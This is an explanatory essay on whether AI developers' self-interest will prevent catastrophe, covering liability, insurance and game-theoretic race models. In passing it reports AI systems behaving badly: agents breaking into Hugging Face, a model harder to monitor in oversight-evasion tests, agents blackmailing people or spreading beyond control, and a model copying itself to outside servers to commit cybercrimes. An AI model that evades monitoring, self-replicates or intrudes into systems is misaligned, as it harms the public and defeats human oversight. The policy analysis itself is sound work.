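# Why the people who build AI may fail to prevent a catastrophe: competition, coordination and the perception of risk

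## Why the builders' own interest might be expected to keep AI safe

A few companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Senior people at several of these companies believe their technology could cause a catastrophe, yet the companies continue to build it quickly. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have offered explanations for this: a developer bears only part of the harm it risks, rivals cannot trust each other to slow down, and people judge rare disasters badly. A simpler view is that there is little reason to worry, because the people who build AI would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else and so will take care to prevent one.

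Events in the first week of September 2026 challenged that view. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run up to then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" on its own cybersecurity risk scale, a rating for systems that may be able to find and use unknown flaws in well-defended computers without a person guiding each step. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

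Three days later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Scaling means training with ever more computing power. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking what the system is doing and why. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable.

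Pachocki did not call for an immediate halt. He thought the best reason to train smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI, and he promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself where necessary. But he also said that OpenAI aims its research at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of improving AI, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he was not endorsing a great acceleration as the right course for researchers collectively. The chief scientist of a leading lab thus distinguished between what his company has reason to do and what everyone together has reason to do. Much of the dispute over the builders' self-interest is about whether the two really differ, and by how much.

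### What kind of catastrophe

Catastrophe in this debate means mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described three routes to it when he spoke to The Hub, a Canadian online publication, in June 2023. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI system to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge might lose out to competitors that let machines make their decisions, until people have no control and no economic use.

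Pachocki's list of dangers, which overlaps with Tegmark's, includes engineered pathogens and agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that can enter all but the most secure infrastructure and trick or blackmail people into helping them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control.

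The argument from self-interest is strongest for extinction, because extinction would kill the staff of every AI company. An epidemic might spare most of them, and a slow loss of control might hurt them only after they had become rich and retired. The discussion below therefore focuses on extinction.

### The argument and its four premises

Yann LeCun has defended the argument in public for years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Unlike LeCun, the other two now warn of disaster. In June 2023, as chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Giving his reasons to The Hub the same month, he said that customers will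 not want dangerous machines, so nobody without bad intentions has an incentive to build them. He also said that superintelligence will not appear suddenly, because engineers will first build systems well below human level, run them in closed environments where they can turn them off, and gradually make them smarter.

The events of 2026 have not changed Yann LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, were "totally preventable" and came from bad engineering.

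LeCun does not lay his case out as a list. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A catastrophe would harm the builders, so they have reason to prevent it.
2. They can see it coming.
3. They weigh it correctly against what they stand to gain.
4. Whoever sees it can stop it, alone or with others.

If all four conditions hold, the builders will prevent the catastrophe. The argument is appealing in large part because it works even if they are wholly selfish.

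The fullest case for the argument comes from someone who works on AI safety and takes the danger seriously. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley in August 2019 when he gave a long interview to a research group, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*; he now leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. He expected AI developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone. He rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power gains something from being able to destroy its enemy, while a developer whose AI destroys the world goes down with it. Shah considered the hard case too, in which the United States and China both believe that whoever builds advanced AI first wins everything. That worried him somewhat. Even so, he thought, extinction is worse than losing, and both sides would take much less risk than the size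 of the prize suggests. (He was speaking only of AI that pursues goals of its own, so murderers with obedient machines fall outside his argument.)

Shah's argument that the builders can see a catastrophe coming depends on gradual progress. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones. He thought that an AI able to end humanity would have to deceive people to do it, and he would be very surprised if no weaker system had been caught deceiving anyone first. But he would expect doom if AI jumped from below human level to far above it within a week. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast, interviewed him again in 2026, he still expected many of the problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. He granted an exception: a system might behave well only while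 it is too weak to take over, so methods that work on weak systems would have to keep working on strong ones without a trial run.

There is less evidence that builders weigh the danger correctly. In 2019 Shah gave the example of fairness. Researchers noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, and a great deal of research on the problem followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The weighing was sensible, but the harm was one that people could observe, measure and correct afterwards. Pachocki's essay is also some evidence, since it shows that someone at the top of a leading lab is alarmed about the risk. He called it absurd for anyone who understands the stakes to race ahead regardless of the consequences.

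The argument that builders have the power to stop is stronger. In a company post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", even though AI agents now do much of the research work. Axios reported that OpenAI used that power to delay Astra and add safety tests after judging that the model might reach the critical level. Where one company cannot do enough alone, it has few others to persuade. In an interview published by Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, listed the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. Shah told 80,000 Hours that disagreement about the danger is by far the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause, and that good scientific evidence that AI would take over, if it ever came, would do more than anything else to make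 a pause possible.

### The example of aviation

LeCun's favourite comparison for AI is the jet engine. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Engineers later made turbojets so reliable that passengers hardly think about them. He expects the same to happen with AI, partly because companies have a commercial interest in safety. A company whose AI is unsafe would lose customers, just as an airline whose planes crash loses passengers.

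Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), say that safety can be profitable when people can trace a harm to the company that caused it and the law makes clear who pays. Their examples are aviation and self-driving cars. Their counterexample is social media, according to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Its harms are hard to attribute to anyone, and the market has done much less to reduce them.

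States raced to build nuclear weapons, but no comparable race followed over reactors, whose accidents first harm the people living near them. LeCun cites nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, as promising technologies that people dropped because they were too dangerous. Orion only partly fits the argument, because the US government was paying for it and no private company had to give up a profit.

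When LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, the editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners had killed thousands of passengers. The industry learned from those crashes what to fix, and it survived every one of them. If AI is to become safe in the same way, its early failures have to be survivable too. LeCun's argument therefore depends, like Shah's optimism, on a long run of small accidents before any large one.

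### What follows if a premise fails

The conclusion needs all four premises, because self-interest alone may not prevent a disaster. Without foresight, a developer with every reason to be careful can still cause a disaster. A developer that foresees the disaster but puts its chance at a hundredth of the true figure will accept a risk it ought to refuse. And one that sees the danger, fears it and judges it correctly may still be unable to stop a rival from causing it.

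An argument with several premises is also weaker than it seems when each premise is considered separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four premises has a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. That leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that self-interest fails to keep AI safe, even though a reasonable person might call each premise very likely.

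If the builders' self-interest has a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of a catastrophe is smaller than that, because the danger may not be real. Suppose there were a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with nobody acting to prevent it. A one-in-three failure of self-interest would then leave a risk of about 1.7 per cent, and less if governments or luck prevented what the builders did not. Someone can therefore think LeCun's argument is badly flawed and still expect things to turn out well. Shah's view is close to this. He finds catastrophe plausible enough to spend his career on, but does not think it is the default outcome.

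### A lake with ten boats

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps determine whether people who see a danger can stop it. Overfishing illustrates its main ideas.

Ten boat owners fish the same lake. An owner who fishes hard this season earns an extra $10,000 but destroys $20,000 worth of future fish. All ten owners share that loss equally, at $2,000 each, so the one who fishes hard comes out $8,000 ahead, whatever the others do. The other nine bear the remaining $18,000 of the loss. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it.

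Every skipper can do this sum, so all ten fish hard. Each gains $10,000 from its own extra catch and loses $2,000 for every boat on the lake, $20,000 in all, and ends up $10,000 worse off than if everyone had held back. Yet no skipper can improve matters alone, because a boat that held back while the others carried on would lose a further $8,000. A set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone is an equilibrium. It can be stable and bad at once. When parties who each act in their own interest together produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached, they have a collective action problem. (The lake is a collective action problem of the type known as a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding out pays best whatever the others do.)

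The skippers can all see that they will suffer from the loss of the fish, and they have the figures right, so they are not fishing hard out of ignorance or recklessness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A skipper could correctly say the same about holding back on the lake, but it would still not pay him to go first. An enforceable quota would change that, since a fine of more than $8,000 would leave him worse off for fishing hard.

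Larger damage can also change the skipper's incentive, even without a quota. If hard fishing destroyed $200,000 worth of fish instead of $20,000, the boat's own share of the loss would be $20,000, twice its gain, and even a selfish skipper would hold back whatever the others did. In general, if fishing hard earns a boat G and does total damage D, shared equally among n boats, it pays whenever G is greater than D/n. The trouble arises when G lies between D/n and D, because the boat then gains by fishing hard while the group as a whole loses.

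In these terms, Shah's claim about extinction is that AI developers fish on the second lake. A loss of fish can be split ten ways, but an executive who helps to cause human extinction loses his whole life however many others die. He weighs his gain against that loss multiplied by the extra chance of extinction that his company's work creates.

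## When the developer bears only part of the harm

Someone can suffer from a disaster and still have too little reason to avoid it, as with the boat owners on the lake. So the first premise of the self-interest argument, that a catastrophe would harm the builders, gives them a reason to prevent it but not necessarily a strong enough one. An AI developer's externality is the extra chance of catastrophe that its work creates, multiplied by the harm to everyone outside the company.

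Much of the benefit also goes to outsiders. A company whose AI finds a cure for cancer will collect only part of what the cure is worth, which by itself would give it too little reason to go ahead. Whether a developer takes too much risk or too little therefore depends on how much of the gain it keeps and how much of the loss it bears.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm will gain $1 trillion if its AI succeeds and lose $0.5 trillion, which is everything it owns, if its AI causes a catastrophe. Call the chance of catastrophe p. The firm breaks even when its expected gain equals its expected loss:

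(1 − p) × 1 = p × 0.5, so 1 = 1.5p, and p = 2/3.

For society as a whole, including the firm, success is worth $10 trillion and a catastrophe costs $100 trillion:

(1 − p) × 10 = p × 100, so 10 = 110p, and p = 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

At any risk between 9 and 67 per cent, the firm gains on average by going ahead, but society loses. At 30 per cent, the firm's expected gain is $0.55 trillion and society's expected loss is $23 trillion.

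With a gain of G and a loss of L, the break-even risk is G/(G + L), which depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The firm keeps a tenth of society's gain but bears only 1/200 of the loss. It would be as cautious as society only if it could lose ten times what it could gain, or $10 trillion, but it owns $0.5 trillion, so no court could make it pay that much.

### Where the rest of the loss goes

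Some of the loss falls on people the firm never has to pay. LeCun's comparison with airlines works because the passengers are customers, who can fly with someone else. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, distinguishes accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm outsiders. He points out that a chatbot that makes things up costs its maker sales, so the maker has a commercial reason to fix it. His example of the other kind is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims were never customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. The result, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that firms capture the gains from frontier development, but the costs of catastrophic risk do not enter their decisions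 about what to release or how far to scale.

A firm may also do more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof", because a court's judgment against it cannot recover the full cost of the harm. The firm in the example loses $0.5 trillion whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $100 trillion, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Limited liability also protects its shareholders, who can lose their investment but not their other property. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect in environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's research on drilling companies, which also found that compulsory insurance can help.

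Human extinction would leave no court to award damages and nobody to receive them, so the prospect of a lawsuit cannot deter a developer from risking it. Only a charge that the developer pays beforehand could affect its decision.

### When the leaders count their own lives

So far the example has counted only money. The people who run the firm also want to stay alive, and Shah's argument that they will be cautious depends on that. Suppose one of them owns 2 per cent of the firm. She gains $20 billion from success and loses $10 billion in a catastrophe, so she breaks even, as the firm does, when the risk of catastrophe is two in three.

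If the catastrophe is extinction and she counts her own life as part of her loss, her break-even point also depends on how much a very rich person values her own life. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and adding that sum to her loss would hardly change her break-even point. If she valued her life at $190 billion, her total loss would be $200 billion, ten times her gain, and she would break even at a one-in-eleven chance of catastrophe, just as society does.

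Work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests that a rich person's life is worth a great deal to her. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, so richer people would give up more of it for another year of life. In one version of the model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a person's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is her consumption as a multiple of the American average. Death counts as zero. An average American scores 6. Someone who consumes a hundred times as much, or about $4 million a year, scores 6.99, and unlimited wealth could only raise her to 7. To gain that last hundredth, she should accept a risk of death of no more than about 1 in 700. By this formula, a rich executive who cared only about her own comfort and survival would be far more careful than society needs her to be.

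That is good support for Shah, but the formula leaves out fame, power and the belief that one is saving the world, and a billionaire may want more of all of these. It also supports Shah only for catastrophes that would probably kill the billionaire. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, by Jones's figures. At $10 million each, that is $13 trillion of harm, far more than any AI company could pay. Yet more than 99 per cent of Americans survived. If an AI company contributed to an epidemic of that size, its leaders would probably survive, and a court could recover only a fraction of the damage. They would therefore have less self-interest in preventing it than in preventing a small accident, which the company would pay for, or extinction, which would kill them.

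### How much risk is worth taking

Jones built his model to work out how much risk society should accept. In its simplest form, AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer for each year of use, and each year carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. If doubling people's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, provided they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as in the formula above, they should stop after four and a half years, by which point the total risk of extinction would be about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not start at all under either assumption.

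A second version compares AI with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Jones uses γ (gamma) for how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| | AI brings 10% growth a year | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
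| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because people soon have nearly all the wellbeing that consumption can give them. Longer life justifies more risk because extra years do not lose their value in that way. A developer who sincerely expects AI to double the human lifespan could use these numbers to defend a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

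Jones describes the yearly risks in the simple model as "completely made up", so we can use his results to see which assumptions matter, but not to determine the right level of risk. He also assumes that everyone shares equally in the gains. In reality, a developer would be risking the lives of billions of people, many of whom might gain much less from success than the developer's staff and shareholders.

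### How much safety is worth buying

Two years later Jones asked how much people should pay to make AI safer, given that someone is going to build it. The calculation starts with an American who values her life at the same $10 million. She would pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes in its baseline case a 1 per cent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a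 pandemic with a death rate of around 0.3 per cent.

Since nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, Jones ran it 10 million times with different ones, drawing the risk of extinction from between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The most serious doubt about the result is that nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk, and if the effect is very small, heavy spending is not justified.

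All these figures are based on self-interest alone and put no value on future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes in general.

Actual spending is far lower. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, over $310 billion a year, and that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Trout put the AI industry's whole research and development budget in 2025 at tens of billions of dollars. Even if all of it had gone to safety, it would have fallen well short of Jones's figure.

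Jones adds up what safety is worth to everyone, but a selfish developer's leaders count only what it is worth to them, so they want to spend less. A $1 billion safety programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 to a person who values her life at $10 million. It would be worth $340 billion to 340 million such people, so as a group they should buy it. Even an executive who valued her own life at $100 billion would gain only $10 million from it. If she owned 2 per cent of the company paying for the programme, her share of the bill would be $20 million, so she would turn it down.

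Jones calls the AI labs' externalities "huge" and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. How much these externalities add to the danger is uncertain. In Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they account for between about a third and just over half of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, and the contest to be first accounts for the rest.

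### What liability, reputation and insurance can do

Developers already face lawsuits, bad publicity and insurance premiums, and these work reasonably well for ordinary accidents. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it.

Insurance can make a firm pay for the risk of an accident before one happens. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $20 billion of damage. An insurer that knew this would charge at least $20 million a year, and a developer that halved the risk would save $10 million a year, even if no accident ever happened. Insurers also promote safety directly. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards and set safety standards. But insurance can also make a firm careless, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. It improves safety only if the insurer checks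 what the firm is doing and charges accordingly.

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He asked which developers a bill of that size would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Based on their 2025 finances, Anthropic and OpenAI might not have been able to unless investors gave them more money, though both have grown a great deal since.

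Trout expected judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes, to be the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thought competition and overconfidence mattered more. His conclusion holds for the sum he chose, but no AI company could pay for the $13 trillion in harm from an epidemic like Covid-19.

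Little of the insurance developers hold today would cover a catastrophe. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of insurers, academics and AI company staff, reports that insurers are also starting to exclude AI risks by name. It estimates that private insurers could just about bear a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything larger.

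American nuclear power already has such an arrangement. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, all the reactor operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed similar rules for AI. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes even if they had not been negligent, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against that liability. He now favours requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they own jointly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and lists liability and compulsory insurance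 among the ways to make them bear costs that now fall on others. Such rules would be national, however, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurance faces serious difficulties when the harm crosses borders.

Reputational losses have no such limit, since a disaster could destroy a company even if no court held it liable. But AI companies share much of their reputation. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the public turned against nuclear power as a whole. A careless AI developer could likewise leave its rivals with most of the reputational damage, which is another externality. After the accident, the American reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and it became unusually effective. They had not done so before it, although the law had already required them for four years to share the cost of one another's disasters.

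No institution can insure against extinction, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. They hope that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes will make extinction less likely. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a more direct approach, in which courts punish near misses according to how bad they could have been. If an incident did little damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion worth, the developer would owe $10 billion. Trout suggests that governments could charge developers a premium for the risk of extinction, which would in effect be a tax. Either charge could be collected before a catastrophe happened. But a court or a government would first have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and persuade others to accept the estimate.

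## How competition to be first reduces spending on safety

The executive who turned down the $1 billion safety programme had no rivals. If she had some, the programme would take time as well as money, and a competitor could use that time to get ahead. A developer already neglects the harm it does to other people because of the externality, and competition can lead it to accept a risk that is bad even for itself.

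Competition reduces spending on safety when it is a race, in which arriving first brings a large extra reward, so competitors work faster and take less care. A drug company that files for a patent a day after its rival may get nothing for years of work, however good its drug is. By contrast, a bakery that opens a month after its rival loses a month's sales but can still win customers by baking better bread. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.

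Several researchers have built mathematical models of a race to AGI. The models below show what follows from their assumptions, but none measures how much a real lab spends on safety or how much more it would spend without rivals.

### A simple model of a race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

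A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. A small cut in safety may well decide the race if µ is small, but usually will not if µ is large, because the teams then tend to differ much more in capability.

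In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or any other team is. Suppose n teams have all chosen the same level of safety, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon).

- The benefit is a better chance of winning, which rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it s × e. The expected benefit is therefore εse/µ.
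- The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway. It had a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Each team goes on cutting until the benefit no longer exceeds the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

(If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety.) The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ set at 1, it comes out as follows:

| | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
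|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 60% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster and it has less reason to be careful. A team that is one of five, for example, expects to win only a fifth of the time. The gain from cutting corners stays the same, since cutting safety by ε improves a team's chance of winning by ε/µ however many rivals it has.

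Each team cuts safety because that is best for itself, but all of them end up worse off, as with the ten boats on the lake. With two teams and e = 1, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 1/2.

In this model, Rohin Shah's claim that extinction is worse than losing means that e, the enmity between teams, is less than 1. The table supports him for two teams when e is 0.5, but with five teams and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

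More teams do not always make matters worse. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weaker ones take risks, and a large field rarely has a weak winner. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five. (Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.)

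People can do little about µ, which depends on the technology, but they can reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which every developer promises to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the losing teams valued those causes as much as their own success, a promise to give away half the prize would halve their enmity, moving them from the top row of the table to the bottom. Firms gain more from joining such a scheme when the race is more dangerous. But a company that won the race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

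### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

An AI company has limited money, chips and researchers, which it can use to go faster or to be safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of what they call "doom". If the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

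The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, the risk makes the expected value of reaching AGI negative, but they keep racing.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Two firms are trying to build AGI. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, while doom costs each of them 100. The chance of doom is 20 per cent, whoever wins. A firm that wins can expect

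0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

The firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, since its payoff would then be 0. But if its rival wins, the firm faces the same chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, and its expected payoff is −20. So if somebody is going to build AGI, the firm would rather be the winner. As Dziuda explained, a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

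Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda think this could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A firm in this position gains from a rule that slows everyone down, so it can want one purely out of self-interest.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms have enough for both speed and safety. Governments that restrict access to computing power could therefore increase the chance of doom in a market with only a few competitors.

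### Can a larger catastrophe fail to deter?

In the example, winning is worth 8 more than losing. Suppose that doom reduced each firm's payoff by 1,000 instead of 100. The winner's expected payoff would then be −192 and the loser's −200, which is still a difference of 8. So a firm in a race seems to have no more reason to hold back when the possible catastrophe is huge than when it is small.

That is the central claim of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players, who could be countries or companies, are racing to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

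- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, because the catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each player hurries to deploy an AGI that it expects to make it worse off.

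If I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100, a player prefers to lead once V passes 1.25, but deployment is worth having only when V passes 26.25. If D rises to 1,000, the second threshold rises to 251.25 and the first stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region without deterring any player from trying to lead.

The algebra is correct, but Tan makes the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy, with the same chance of disaster, since the follower's payoff includes the full expected loss from a catastrophe. The players never compare deploying with both of them waiting.

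Suppose instead that if one player holds back, the other deploys with probability q, and that each gets 0 if nobody deploys. Holding back now has an expected cost of q(1 − π)D. Deploying is better only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe cancels out only when a player is certain that the other will deploy (q = 1). In the example with a prize of 10 and no deployment cost, a player facing a catastrophe of 100 should deploy if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to deploy. For a catastrophe of 1,000, that threshold rises to 96 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore deters deployment unless each player is almost certain that the other will go ahead.

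Tan answers that the race has already begun, so each player should expect the other to keep going. He contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published in 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan also accepts that the leader could go back to weighing the catastrophe against the prize if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment.

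A firm's choices may also depend on what it sees its rival do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop, and each sees immediately when the other has stopped. Better technology brings in more profit, but every advance risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue alone only while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the added risk. For example, it continues if another month of development would raise its profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but stops once the gain has fallen to 1 per cent.

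Neither firm goes beyond that point in any equilibrium. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to continue. A disaster would harm both firms, as in Tan's model, but a higher risk makes them stop earlier. Competition may still take them further than a monopolist would go.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists modelled firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The firms race if the danger is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either at levels in between. The size of the danger does therefore make a difference, but this is only partly reassuring, because a small risk adds up over a long race. A 1 per cent risk each year comes to about 40 per cent over 50 years. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

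### Three labs and a common rule

Gan's model includes both the contest to be first and the externality, and estimates how much they speed up AI companies. It covers a dangerous period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They always use 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

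Going slower gives safety research more time, and a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But going slower also means living longer with AI that is already dangerous. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab with a head start is more likely to win it. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

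When the labs race, they put half their computing power into capabilities, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their combined value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

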